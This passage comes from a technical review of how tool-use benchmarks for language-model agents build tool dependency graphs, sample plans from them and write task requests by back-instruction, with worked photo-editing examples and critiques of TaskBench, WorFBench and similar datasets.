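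The probabilities are fairly well calibrated. If they were perfectly calibrated, 80% of the pairs with a probability of 0.8 would be real links. The average gap between the probabilities and the actual share of real links was 0.06 for the Hugging Face tools and 0.11 for the multimedia tools.

Guo and colleagues compared the resulting arrows with those in TaskBench's three graphs. For the last column below, we calculated the precision of a program that answers "yes" for every pair of different tools. Such a program would have a recall of 1.00 on all three graphs.

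| Tool set | Precision | Recall | Precision of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Multimedia | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Daily-life services | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The near-perfect result for daily-life services is meaningless because every pair of tools in that graph is linked. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset's strong structural consistency. They also used a threshold of 0.02 for this dataset, so the program drew an arrow even when the model gave a link a very low probability.

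The other two results are much better than always answering "yes", but it isn't clear that they measure the right thing. Shen and colleagues built both graphs by type matching, so a few lines of code that compared types would reproduce them exactly. A model that sensibly rejected the arrow from sentiment analysis to translation would have lower recall as a result. Some of the model's 56 or so missing Hugging Face arrows may therefore be improvements on the graph, but the score doesn't show how many.

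Guo and colleagues then applied the method to 197 tools from several domains. The resulting graph has 13,137 arrows, 34% of all possible arrows, so on average 67 other tools can follow each tool. That seems high for a collection that includes both image models and taxi-booking tools, and there was no reference graph for the full set to check it against.

Models are known to be weak at identifying links between tools in different domains. *In-N-Out* (2025) provides labelled graphs that record which output fits which input, so researchers can test how well models build them. On AppWorld's connected apps, the model labelled 46% of the strong links between domains as no link at all, compared with 18% of those within a domain. A benchmark built from a graph with this bias would include too few plans that cross between apps.

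The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of tools. Guo and colleagues needed 63 minutes for the 23 Hugging Face tools, or about seven and a half seconds per pair. At that speed, the 2.5 billion ordered pairs in the library of 50,011 tools used by Yue and colleagues would take about 600 years.

Yue and colleagues therefore shortlisted pairs whose descriptions and inputs looked compatible. Three models voted on the direction of each link, a fourth broke ties, and a link needed a combined score of at least 0.7. This took about 3.4 million judgments. The graph has 147,503 required and optional links, roughly one in 17,000 of those possible, and 16,991 tools have neither kind. Some of these tools must really be unconnected to any other. Others may have links that the shortlist missed, since the models voted only on shortlisted pairs.

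A cheaper option is to train a small classifier to judge which tools can follow which. *Tool Graph Retriever* (2025) uses one to build a graph that helps an agent find the tools it needs. Search with this graph found 73.6% of the right tools in its top five results, against 74.5% with a graph annotated by hand, so the automatic graph is nearly as good for search. But search is an easier test than writing reference plans, because a false arrow adds at most an unnecessary suggestion to a search, while in a reference plan it puts an error in the answer that models are scored against.

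*Tool Graph Retriever* also gives a reason why graph density varies so much between tool sets. A tool with many features can finish a job alone and rarely depends on others, while specialised tools depend on each other more. A sparse graph may therefore just mean that each tool has many features.

### Testing links by running the tools

The most direct way to find out whether one tool's output fits another is to try it. In *GOAT*, a model generates inputs for the first tool, runs it, and checks whether the result can fill an input of the second. This would catch a `customer_number` that fits an `account` field despite the different names. Trying every pair is impractical, so the method starts with a graph that has far too many arrows, removes the obviously incompatible ones with quick checks, and applies slower, more precise checks only to the rest.

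*ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) combines parameter matching with experiments of this kind. Matching takes almost no effort, but it only works for tools that declare what they return. Many tools don't, and the experiments were the main source of arrows. The queries for these experiments come only from the tools' interfaces. The same graph serves every task in a benchmark, so using the test tasks to find links would have given every agent that used the graph an unfair advantage.

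Running tools requires working software, which rules out TaskBench's daily-life services. It is also risky if a tool sends messages or spends money. A successful run can be misleading too, as with the hotel number that happens to be a valid restaurant number.

### Designing tools that fit together

Khandelwal and colleagues have a model generate tools and the links between them together, which avoids guessing how existing tools connect. For each of 20 domains, such as insurance or online banking, the model starts with a few basic tools and adds more for the people, objects and activities that Wikipedia and Wikidata associate with the domain. It then makes the tools' inputs more realistic by adding nested fields, default values and rules about which inputs are required. For example, a maintenance tool requires the interval in days only if the maintenance is recurring.

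In the next stage, the model writes tools that connect the existing ones through shared inputs and outputs, such as a `technician_id`. Its instructions allow connections only through identical names. This makes name matching much more reliable than it is for tools from different companies, but a language model still checks each match before the program draws an arrow. The last stage adds variations, such as searching for a product by name or by category.

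The evidence that this gives better links is indirect. Khandelwal and colleagues trained three models on dialogues made with invented tools, and separately on dialogues made with real ones from the marketplace RapidAPI. On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard (version 3), Llama-3.1-70B scored 39.75% after training on the invented tools and 37.38% after training on the real ones. The two smaller models also did better with invented tools, by about three points. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that real tools lack explicit links between their parameters, which may put noisy arrows in the graph. But the invented tools also had more inputs and more complex ones, which could explain the difference equally well. On average across three other tests, the 70B model did slightly better with the real tools (57.4% against 56.6%).

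Their ablation doesn't settle the question either. They removed the planner, the final editing of the dialogues, and the way the system draws sequences from the graph, one at a time, but they never removed the graph builder. The method also can't link tools that already exist, which limits its use for benchmark builders.

### Reading links from recorded runs

When agents have already used a set of tools, their records show which links worked in practice. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, collected more than 200,000 such records, many from real MCP servers. A program looks at each pair of adjacent calls and draws one of three kinds of arrow, using fixed rules and no language model:

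- A data link means that the second call used a value from the first call's output, and the types of the two fields match.
- A state link means that the first call changed an object and the second call read or changed the same object.
- A retry link means that the first call failed, the agent switched to another tool, and that call succeeded.

In the finished graph, 69% of the arrows are data links, 6% are retry links, and 25% are state links, which type matching would find only by chance.

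Each arrow also has a weight, w = Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is how often call i occurs in the records and Nᵢⱼ is how often call j comes directly after it. If "deblur" occurs 200 times and "caption" comes directly after it 50 times, the arrow from "deblur" to "caption" has a weight of 0.25. The program drops rare arrows, which removes some coincidental links. Another check removes false data links that come from common constants. For example, many calls include the setting `limit=10`. If the previous call's output also contains the number 10, a program without this check would record a data link between the two calls.

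Each point in this graph represents a tool with a particular pattern of inputs, because the same tool may return different things and lead to different next steps when its inputs differ. The graph has 77,760 points for 2,042 tools, with an average of 2.3 outgoing arrows per point.

Dong and colleagues didn't measure how many arrows are correct. Instead, they generated training tasks from the graph and tested a model trained on them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on five benchmarks. They then repeated this with parts of the graph removed or replaced:

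| Graph used for training tasks | AutomationBench | BFCL V4 | τ³-Bench Banking | Average drop over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 45.8 | 74.3 | 34.0 | – |
| Links judged by a language model | 37.8 | 66.9 | 26.7 | 6.8 |
| No data links | 38.2 | 62.4 | 29.8 | 7.4 |
| No state links | 36.5 | 70.1 | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| No retry links | 43.9 | 72.8 | 32.6 | 1.4 |

This is the best evidence so far that recorded links are better than a language model's predictions, at least for producing training tasks. It also shows that a graph with only data links would miss a lot. State links are a quarter of the arrows, but removing them lowered performance about as much as removing the data links did, and much more on the banking tasks.

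The method can only find links that agents have already used, so a new tool has no arrows until an agent runs it. The weights reflect the habits of past agents, good or bad. A benchmark also needs to treat retry links separately. If one search tool fails and an agent tries another, the second doesn't depend on the first, and a reference plan that treated the arrow as a dependency would require the failed call.

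The restriction to adjacent calls is a particular problem for branching plans. Suppose an agent handles the photo request in the order deblur, caption, translate, detect objects. The program finds the data links from "deblur" to "caption" and from "caption" to "translate", but misses the one from "deblur" to "detect objects" because two other calls come between them. To find that link, it needs another record in which detection directly follows deblurring. One record is enough for a chain, because every dependency joins two adjacent calls. When a plan branches from a single call, only one branch can directly follow that call in each record, so the program needs several records in different orders to find all the links.

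## How a plan is drawn from the tool graph

Once builders have a tool graph, a program can pick out small pieces of it to use as plans. Shen and colleagues write this step for TaskBench as

Sample(G, mode, size) → Gₛ

G is the tool graph, the mode is a shape (single tool, chain or DAG), and the size is the number of tools, from 1 to 10. The result Gₛ consists of some of the tools in G and some of the arrows between them. A language model adds the input values only after it has written the request.

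The tools in Gₛ form a set, so each one can appear only once. This rules out the photo plan with German object names, which calls "translate" twice.

### Shapes and sizes in TaskBench

Shen and colleagues draw single tools, chains and DAGs in the ratio 3:7:8, or about 17%, 39% and 44% of plans. They also give nine weights for the number of tools in a plan. The weights start at 0.1, peak at 0.3 for the third size, and fall to 0.025 for each of the three largest sizes. These probably apply to plans with 2 to 10 tools, because the 3:7:8 ratio already sets the share of single-tool plans. The weights add up to 1.025, so they need slight rescaling. If so, 59% of the chains and DAGs have two to four tools, and 7% have eight or more.

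A plan's shape and size aren't fully independent. Two tools can form a chain, but a connected plan that isn't a chain needs at least three. If a program rejects impossible combinations of shape and size and draws again, its DAGs will be larger than its chains on average, so comparing the two groups will partly mean comparing sizes.

### From random walks to branching plans

The simplest way to draw a plan is a random walk, which starts at one tool and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen arrow. Suppose a small tool graph has five tools:

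| Tool | Tools that can follow it |
|---|---|
| deblur | caption, detect objects, print |
| caption | translate, print |
| detect objects | translate |
| translate | none |
| print | none |

A walk from "deblur" has three possible next steps. If it goes to "caption", it can continue to "translate" or "print", and then it has to stop. There are four possible walks from "deblur", with these probabilities if every choice is equally likely:

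- deblur, caption, translate (1/6)
- deblur, caption, print (1/6)
- deblur, detect objects, translate (1/3)
- deblur, print (1/3)

All four are chains. Each step adds one tool and an arrow to it from the tool added just before, so no tool can have two arrows leaving it or two arriving. The walk cannot produce the photo plan, even though the graph contains all of the plan's arrows, because the arrow to "detect objects" has to start at "deblur" after the walk has already moved on to "caption".

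To create branches, the program has to keep a list of the tools it has added and let a new arrow start at any of them. It can then add "caption" after "deblur", go back to "deblur" to add "detect objects", and add "translate" after "caption". To create joins, it also has to be able to draw more than one arrow to the same tool. For example, "print" needs arrows from both "deblur" and "caption". If every arrow runs from a tool already in the plan to the one being added, the plan can't contain a loop, even if the tool graph does.

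To draw joins correctly, the program also needs information about which arrows fill different inputs. Otherwise it might join "caption" and "detect objects" at "translate", which takes only one text at a time.

Keeping every arrow between the chosen tools does not always give a correct plan. For "deblur", "caption" and "print", it correctly restores the arrow that carries the photo to "print", but the plan is still a chain. In TaskBench's daily-life graph, where any tool can follow any other, it would give six arrows among any three tools, including loops.

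Many systems that generate training data use walks anyway. *ASTRA* (2026) has a language model propose sequences of tools, links tools that appear next to each other, and walks through the resulting graph to get new sequences. Dong and colleagues use a random walk that accounts for the state, and keep only the tasks that work when replayed.

*Agent-World* (2026) gives each arrow a weight of 3 if the second tool strictly needs the first one's output, 2 if it could get the value in another way, and 1 if the tools are unrelated. The walk favours heavier arrows, and the arrows of weight 1 prevent dead ends. Because the walk can follow arrows of weight 1, neighbouring calls in the resulting list may be independent, even though the list looks like a chain. For tasks with conditions, loops or combined results, a language model writes a Python program that solves the task, without using the graph.

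### Making sure every input has a source

A random walk can also leave a tool without an input it needs. In the walk "deblur, caption, print", the print tool receives the caption but not the sharpened photo it needs.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a rule that every required input of a tool must come from the user or from a tool already in the plan. It uses the rule to generate training conversations with 842 tools in 85 simulated environments.

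A language model first sorts the inputs into external ones, such as a city, which a user can supply, and internal ones, such as a `hotel_id`, which a user is unlikely to know. When the sampler picks a tool, it accepts any input that is optional, external, or already produced by an earlier tool. For any other input, it follows the graph's arrows backwards to the tools that produce the missing value, picks one at random, and checks that tool's inputs the same way.

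Suppose the sampler picks a holiday-booking tool that needs a `hotel_id` and a `flight_id`. It then works backward and adds a hotel search and a flight search, which need only places and dates from the user. The two searches are independent of each other and join at the booking. A forward walk would have reached the booking from only one of them.

The published algorithm doesn't fully enforce the rule. It goes back at most three levels and skips an input if no tool can supply it, so it can still add a tool with a missing input.

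Once a tool's inputs have sources, the sampler chooses what comes next. In the paper's main text, it randomly picks between 1 and k of the tools that can follow, so the plan can branch, but the algorithm in the appendix picks only one. A program that followed the appendix would still produce joins, but one call would feed two later calls only if a later tool reused an earlier output.

The sampler returns an ordered list of tools, which the system later divides into conversation turns of one to five tools. In the holiday example, the list would be "search hotels, search flights, book holiday", which doesn't show that the searches are independent. A benchmark builder who used this method would have to store which output filled which input.

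Training the small model Qwen3-4B on the finished conversations, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, raised its score on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard (version 3) from 33.5 to 48.5. The ablations test the training method, the rewriting of requests and the reward, but not the sampler, so it isn't clear how much the sampler contributed.

### Running the tools while drawing the plan

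A plan can have a source for every input and still fail when run. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model call real tools as it builds the plan. It uses 993 tools from 240 live MCP servers.

In an early trial without a tool graph, the model received random tools, and the output of one call was never usable as an input to the next. Nearly all the resulting tasks needed a single lookup. Lu, Wang and colleagues then built a graph of about 83,000 links, each rated by a language model as high, medium or low confidence. The exploration now works as follows:

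1. A program picks a starting tool that has at least two high-confidence successors, so that the plan has room to branch.
2. The model calls the tool and sees the real output.
3. The program offers the model a random selection of tools that can follow any of the calls made so far, leaving out low-confidence links.
4. The model calls several of these tools at once, continues from a single call, or combines earlier outputs in one call.
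5. The last two steps repeat until the model has used up its budget of calls or no successors remain.

At each step, the model is offered tools that can follow any earlier call, so after captioning it can go back to the "deblur" call and continue from there, which a random walk can't do. Each node in the finished graph stores a tool, its inputs and its output.

A model then chooses some of the calls and writes a task around them, and the remaining calls serve as distractors. After quality checks, 9,749 explored graphs yielded 5,144 tasks, averaging 3.0 calls each. Lu, Wang and colleagues hold out 200 tasks for testing and use the rest for training.

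The shape of a task can differ from the shape of the exploration behind it. In one of their examples, the task is to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. This takes two independent calls to the same lookup tool, though the exploration may well have included longer chains. Being able to use the same tool twice in a plan is also an advantage over TaskBench's sampling step.

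Using live tools limits the possible plans. Lu, Wang and colleagues excluded servers that require a user login or store any state between calls. This makes the calls safer and easier to replay, but it removes most state dependencies, such as a calendar search that must run after an update. Generating the whole dataset cost about $47,000.

### Joining several chains

Another way to get a branching plan is to draw chains first and connect them afterwards, as *AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) does to make training tasks. Its program searches each tool graph for long chains, starting from tools with no incoming arrows or many outgoing ones, and adds random walks for variety. It then combines several chains with some scattered tools, and discards any group that overlaps too much with an earlier one.

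The program connects the scattered tools to the chains by inserting virtual tools, which represent steps such as comparing two values, filtering a list or combining results. The agent can't call virtual tools, so it has to do these steps itself. The program keeps the order of each chain and adds no backward arrows, so the result is always a DAG.

Virtual tools are a sensible way to represent the reasoning between calls, but they complicate measurements of a plan's shape. If a virtual step combines a caption with a list of objects for the final answer, it adds one to the plan's depth without adding a tool call. To find which real calls can run at the same time, a builder has to trace the dependencies through the virtual steps and then leave those steps out.

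The team uses the same method for 43,851 standard tasks and 2,004 challenge tasks. To make tasks harder, it varies the number and length of the chains and adds more scattered tools. It also adds records to the simulated databases, such as similar customers or extra eligibility rules, and makes requests less direct. Database changes can make a task harder without changing its plan, so two tasks with identical graphs may differ greatly in difficulty.

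### Setting depth, width and distractors

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) control the graph more directly in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* by inventing all the functions. Their generator, FuncBenchGen, gives the functions meaningless names such as `func_yep` and links them through matching types and subtypes of values. The model sees the functions, some starting values and the name of a target value, but not the dependency graph. Since the generator makes new functions for each test, a model can't have seen the answers in training.

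The generator first makes a chain of the required depth that ends at the target. It then adds each remaining function as a new parent, which supplies an input to a function already in the plan. This creates joins. It produces a call like "deblur", whose output goes to two later calls, only if the generator attaches a new parent to several functions at once.

Maekawa and colleagues count depth in arrows, so their figure is one lower than the number of calls on the longest path. For a plan with five functions, the possible shapes are:

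| Depth in arrows | Depth in calls | Width | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | four independent calls feed the target |
| 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 | short chain with two extra functions |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | longer chain with one extra function |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | a single chain |

If the number of functions is fixed, making a plan deeper eventually makes it narrower. A test that varies only the depth setting therefore can't separate the effect of longer chains from the effect of fewer branches. Separating them would require plans of different sizes.

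The number of required functions has a large effect of its own on success. Averaged over the depth and distractor settings, GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks with five required functions, 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with twenty.

The generator can also add distractors, which are functions the task doesn't need. A connected distractor can use the output of a needed function but doesn't lead to the target. In the photo task, this might be a tool that reads the caption aloud. A disconnected distractor, such as a currency converter, has no link to the plan. Connected distractors hurt most models' performance the most, while GPT-5 did slightly better with disconnected distractors than with none. The number of extra tools is therefore a poor measure of how much harder they make a task.

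*OrchDAG* (Lu, Liu and Dong, 2025) sets the height and width of a plan before choosing all its tools. It takes a few real tools from existing datasets as the first layer and draws a random template for the rest. A language model then invents tools to fill the template layer by layer. Each input of an invented tool must come from an output of one of its parents, usually under a different name, so the arrows represent real data dependencies. *OrchDAG* also adds irrelevant tools to the list given to the planning model.

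Their 250 test items have an average height of 2.7 and an average width of 3.1, so most of the plans are fairly shallow. About a quarter of the items have a second turn, which is of one of three types:

- The user asks for something unrelated, which needs a completely new plan.
- The user asks for something that builds on earlier results, so the new plan refers to calls from the previous one.
- A tool has failed, and the new plan contains only the unfinished part of the old one.

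If "translate" times out in the photo task, the correct second plan has one call, which uses the English caption from the first turn. Repeating the whole plan would give the same answer but waste three calls. The pipeline could produce longer conversations, but Lu, Liu and Dong tested only two turns.

### Requiring a minimum number of calls

A task can use as many calls as its sampled plan contains, but it may not need that many. A builder may draw a six-call plan without noticing that two other tools in the list can do the same job.

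Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, check for such shortcuts with a program. The benchmark has 1,665 tools for a simulated retail business, and each tool turns some types of information into others. For example, one tool might take a product name and a store name and return the stock level. A task starts with a set of known types D₀ and asks for a set of target types Y. After a successful call to a tool τ, the known types are

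Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ D_out(τ)

where D_out(τ) is the set of types that τ returns. By following all the calls that are possible from each set of known types, the program finds the call sequences that lead from D₀ to Y. It discards a task if there are none, and Liu, Lin and colleagues keep only tasks whose shortest solution has at least five distinct calls. This leaves 327 tasks with shortest solutions of five to nine calls.

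This is a much stronger guarantee than the size of a sampled plan, but it doesn't determine the plan's shape. A chain of five calls passes the filter, and so does a plan in which four independent lookups feed one final call, although the first has a depth of five and the second a depth of two.

The tool list already contains near-copies of useful tools, with descriptions that warn they are unreliable. Because Liu, Lin and colleagues know the possible solutions, they can also block tools on some of the solution paths, replacing them with ones that fail or do something else, while leaving at least one path open. GPT-5.4 answered 52% of tasks correctly with no blocking, about 30% with a single path left, and 11% when only the longest path remained. Accuracy also generally fell as the shortest solution grew longer, even without blocking.

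### What sampling distorts

The share of branching tasks in a benchmark reflects the builder's settings. TaskBench has many of them because Shen and colleagues chose the ratio 3:7:8, not because they found it among users. Their earlier HuggingGPT requests, which annotators wrote without starting from a plan, had a very different mix:

| Shape | HuggingGPT requests | TaskBench sampling ratio |
|---|---|---|
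| Single tool | 41% | 17% |
| Chain | 55% | 39% |
| DAG | 4% | 44% |

The HuggingGPT column isn't a reliable estimate of what users need either. Annotators may write simpler requests than users do, and GPT-4 produced the plans that determined the shapes. A reliable estimate would need a sample of real requests and a carefully checked plan for each. Logs of agents' calls wouldn't be enough, because they don't show which calls were independent.

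The mix of shapes affects any single average a benchmark reports. A model that scores 90 on single tools, 80 on chains and 60 on DAGs would average 73 with TaskBench's mix and 83 with HuggingGPT's. A builder can avoid this by reporting a score for each shape.

Sampling also affects which tools appear in plans. A random walk reaches a tool with many incoming arrows more often than one with few, whether or not people use it more. The frequency weights of Dong and colleagues bring the walk closer to how past agents used the tools.

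Generated tasks can also be much shallower than the tools allow. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compares the longest chain that each tool set could support with the chains in the tasks generated from it. ToolLLM, the project behind ToolBench, has tools that could support deep chains, but most of its tasks are shallow. The paper attributes this to how the tasks were generated. This is probably partly right, but the longest route through a tool graph may include links that make no sense together, so a builder shouldn't expect useful tasks to reach the maximum depth.

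## How a task description is written from a plan

A sampled plan is just a few tools joined by arrows. To use it as a benchmark item, a builder also needs a request that the plan answers and a value for every input. In back-instruction, a language model supplies both. It reads a plan and writes a request, which is the reverse of what the tested models will do. Shen and colleagues describe the method for TaskBench as two steps:

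BackInstruct₁(Gₛ) → I

BackInstruct₂(Gₛ, I) → {P, Ḡ}

Gₛ is the sampled plan and I is the request, or instruction. P is a list of the task's steps in words, and Ḡ is the finished plan with all its inputs, which becomes the reference plan.

### The two steps on the photo task

Suppose the sampler has drawn the photo plan. In the first step, GPT-4 receives the four tools with their descriptions and types, along with the three arrows. The plan doesn't specify which photo to use or why anyone would want a German caption, so GPT-4 has to invent a situation. It might write: "This photo (example.jpg) came out blurry. Please sharpen it, then give me a German caption for the sharp version and a list of the objects in it." The prompt requires every image, audio or video file to be named "example".

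In the second step, the model uses the request and the sampled plan to fill in the rest:

| Step | Tool | Input | Source of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Sharpen the photo | deblur | example.jpg | the request |
| 1. Describe the sharp photo | caption | output of step 0 | arrow from "deblur" |
| 2. Put the description into German | translate | output of step 1 | arrow from "caption" |
| 3. List the objects in the sharp photo | detect objects | output of step 0 | arrow from "deblur" |

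Only one value here comes from the request, because the arrows determine the other three. A travel booking would take many more from the request, such as dates and places.

GPT-4 writes out the whole plan again in this step, so the finished plan can differ from the sampled one. In an example Shen and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the sampler drew five tools, including one that applies the style of one image to another, but the finished plan has four tools and no style transfer. The request mentions a second image as a style reference, but GPT-4 passed that image to the colouring tool. A program can catch such changes by comparing the graphs of the two plans.

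Although the formulas have two steps, the model writes everything in a single response to TaskBench's prompt. The response has separate fields for the task's steps, the request, the plan, and comments from an imaginary strict teacher. The task's steps come first, so the model writes the request right after an ordered list of actions. This may be one reason many TaskBench requests read like such a list.

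### Good and bad requests

A request has to contain enough information to determine the plan without spelling it out. Here are four ways to word the photo task:

| Request | Problem |
|---|---|
| "This photo (example.jpg) came out blurry. Please sharpen it, then give me a German caption for the sharp version and a list of the objects in it." | none |
| "Run deblur on example.jpg. Send the result to caption and the caption to translate. Also run detect objects on the deblurred photo." | gives away the tools and the arrows |
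| "Sharpen my photo, then give me a German caption and a list of the objects in it." | no photo |
| "I need a sharper copy of example.jpg, a German caption for it, and a list of the objects in the original." | detection no longer depends on deblurring |

A model can answer the second request by copying it into the required format, so the item tests little more than reading. The prompt for TaskBench requires each request to be clear, practical and self-contained, with any text or files included, but it has no rule against naming tools.

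The third request breaks the rule that a request must be self-contained. Its reference plan might still use example.jpg, since GPT-4 has the naming convention, but a tested model would have to guess the file name. A model that sensibly asked for the photo would lose marks. Shen and colleagues found a real example in their data, in which the user asks for a summary of a long text and an image of its main idea but never provides the text.

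The fourth request is perfectly clear but doesn't match the plan, and a check of the tool names alone would miss this.

In TaskBench's set of Hugging Face tools, requests for chains and DAGs both average about 46 words, so their length doesn't show whether the plan branches. Requests for single tools average 28 words.

### Testing back-instruction against its rivals

Shen and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-4 to write an item:

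- Back-instruction provides the sampled tools and arrows.
- Back-instruction without arrows provides only the sampled tools.
- Self-instruct provides descriptions of all the tools and some handwritten examples, and GPT-4 chooses the tools itself before writing a request and a plan.

Three experts rated 50 anonymised samples from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were:

| Method | Naturalness | Complexity | Alignment | Overall |
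|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-instruction | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 3.85 |
| Without arrows | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 3.44 |
| Self-instruct | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 | 2.61 |

The experts judged complexity by the depth of the task, the number of tools and the links between them. Back-instruction scores higher because its sampler sets all of these, whereas self-instruct leaves them to GPT-4, which tends to choose simple plans. In the paper's example, GPT-4 chose a chain of three tools. A builder who told the model to use five tools in a branching plan might remove much of the difference without a tool graph.

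"Naturalness" is a slightly misleading name, because the experts rated how typical the links between the tools were and how relevant the task was to real use. A request can do well on both without sounding like something a person would ask. The paper's examples are not very convincing here. The back-instructed request is to make an image from a music file, merge it with a photo, colour it in the style of another picture, and then search it for text. The self-instruct request is to colour a black-and-white picture of an old newspaper, restyle it as a modern newspaper, and extract its text. It is arguably easier to imagine someone making the newspaper request, although the text could be extracted without colouring the picture.

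Alignment measures how well the plan fulfils the request, and the three methods score almost equally on it. This is surprising because Shen and colleagues argue that starting from a plan greatly reduces the risk of hallucination, yet in this test a model that generated both the request and the plan matched them just as well. However, its plans were simpler, and a simple plan is easier to match to a request.

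The sample is too small to support fine comparisons. The paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied, but a standard deviation of 1 point would be plausible on a 5-point scale. It also isn't clear whether there were 50 samples per method or 50 in total. With 50 per method, the standard error of a difference between two averages would be 0.2, so the effect of the arrows on naturalness (0.45) would be a little over two standard errors. With 50 in total, the standard error would be about 0.34, and the same effect could easily be chance. The gap between back-instruction and self-instruct (1.71 for naturalness) is too large to be chance in either case.

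The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 wrote richer items when it received a sampled plan, and weaker evidence that the arrows helped. It doesn't show how back-instructed requests compare with those of real users, because none of the samples came from users. It also can't show whether newer models would need a sampled plan to write varied and complex tasks.

### Branching tasks in OpenCATP

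Wu and colleagues also used back-instruction with GPT-4 for the 24 non-sequential tasks in OpenCATP, starting from branching subgraphs of a tool graph.

Each description comes with 100 data samples that supply the images, so it works like a template and doesn't mention a file. It begins with a phrase such as "given a noisy image" and then names the results the user wants. One of the demonstrations that Wu and colleagues wrote for their prompts has a low-resolution grey image as input and two numbered outputs, a repaired image and an English class label. Its plan first colours the image, then enlarges it on one branch and classifies it on the other.

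This wording reveals much of the plan. Someone with a bad photo would normally just send it, but a text-only planner can't see it, so the description has to list the photo's defects. "Low-resolution" points directly to the enlarging tool, and "grey" to the colouring tool. The numbers make the second output hard to overlook.

However, the numbers don't show where the plan should branch, so the classifier could take either the coloured image or the enlarged one. This ambiguity matters less in OpenCATP than it would in TaskBench, because Wu and colleagues score the outputs and don't compare the model's plan with the one GPT-4 described.

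### Starting from the request

A builder can also start with a request and work out its plan. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, did this for WorFBench, a benchmark with 2,146 test items that cover tool calls, reasoning problems, simulated environments and everyday how-to questions. They took the tool-calling requests from two older collections, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, which already had a correct list of calls for each request but no graph. They then derived the graph as follows:

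1. GPT-4 writes a thought that could have led to each call, and a program runs the call to get its result.
2. From the thought, the call and the result, GPT-4 writes a short description of the step. Together, these descriptions form an ordered list.
3. A search program uses each description to look up a function. If it finds the wrong one, the description is too vague or inaccurate, and the builders discard the task. This check removed 15% of the data.
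4. GPT-4 draws arrows between the numbered steps.
5. A program sorts the graph back into a list and discards the task if the order has changed. This removed 30%.

The last check is a topological sort, in which the program repeatedly removes the lowest-numbered step that doesn't depend on any remaining step. In one WorFBench item, the user wants to know whether two email addresses are disposable and which mail servers handle them. Steps 1 and 2 check the two addresses, and steps 3 and 4 look up their mail servers. The reference graph has arrows from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. The program can start with 1 or 2, so it removes 1. It can then remove 2 or 3, so it removes 2, followed by 3 and 4. This matches the original order, so the item passes.

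This check is weaker than it may seem. If every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one, the lowest remaining step is never waiting for anything, so the sort always returns the original order. If an arrow runs the other way, the original order is impossible. The check therefore only finds arrows that point backwards. Suppose the recorded order for the photo task is deblur (1), caption (2), translate (3), detect objects (4):

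| Arrows drawn by GPT-4 | Check | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 2→3, 1→4 | passes | correct |
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 | passes | a false dependency turns the plan into a chain |
| 1→2, 2→3 | passes | detection no longer uses the sharp photo |
| 1→2, 2→3, 4→1 | fails | detection comes before deblurring |

The email item seems to contain false dependencies. Looking up a mail server requires only the address, which the user has already given, so all four calls could run at once. A user might want to skip the lookup for a disposable address, but the request doesn't include that condition. Qiao and colleagues also checked the test set by hand, but a reader can easily accept a dependency arrow that follows the order of the sentence, as this item shows.

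WorFBench's requests came before its graphs, but users didn't necessarily write them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* that language models wrote ToolBench's tasks, and Shen and colleagues report that ToolAlpaca used self-instruct. The tasks in *MCPAgentBench* (2025) are closer to real use. People selected all 178 from real-world datasets, then reviewed them to make sure that each had only one solution.

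### What each direction guarantees

Starting from a plan lets a builder control its shape and size and how often each tool appears. It also ensures that the item has an intended solution made of available tools. But the request may not make sense, because the model has to write one for whatever tools the sampler draws, even if nobody would use them together. In one item that Shen and colleagues class as impractical, the user quotes a comment that praises a training video and asks for the video to be sped up. The user wants the comment's sentiment analysed, the comment expanded, the video found and its speed changed. Each part uses an available tool, but the request as a whole has no plausible purpose.

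If the request is written before the plan, its parts belong together to the extent that its author had a purpose in mind. The main risk is then an incorrect plan. The builder also has less control over the mix of plans. For example, few of HuggingGPT's requests needed a branching plan. Filters can distort the mix further. Qiao and colleagues discard tasks for which GPT-4 draws a backward arrow, and these may well include some of the dependencies that are hardest to understand.

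Neither direction guarantees that the reference plan is the only good one. *MCPAgentBench* handles this by choosing tasks with a unique solution, which makes scoring simple but excludes requests with several reasonable answers. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025), which has 95 everyday tasks for 527 tools, instead uses a language model to judge the outcome of each task, so any plan that achieves it can count as correct.

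Wu and colleagues use both directions. They write their branching test tasks from plans, but for training data they start from a task and search the tool graph for subgraphs that might solve it. They leave out irrelevant tools and discard plans that can't run. This works well for training because a plan that runs but solves the task badly still provides useful feedback, though a reference plan has to meet a higher standard.

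### Recipes, joined errands and missing context

Many generated requests contain one phrase per tool, joined by words such as "first", "then" and "finally". If the plan is a chain, a model can often recover it by matching each phrase to a tool name and keeping the order. The same wording can suggest false dependencies in a branching plan, because independent steps also have to be written in some order.

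People are more likely to describe what they want to achieve. Someone might write, "I want to put this picture on my German travel blog, but it's too blurry. What should I write under it, and which tags should I use?" The model has to work out that the tags can come from object detection, and it is unclear whether they should be in German. Vaguer requests test planning better, but they make it harder to justify a single reference plan.

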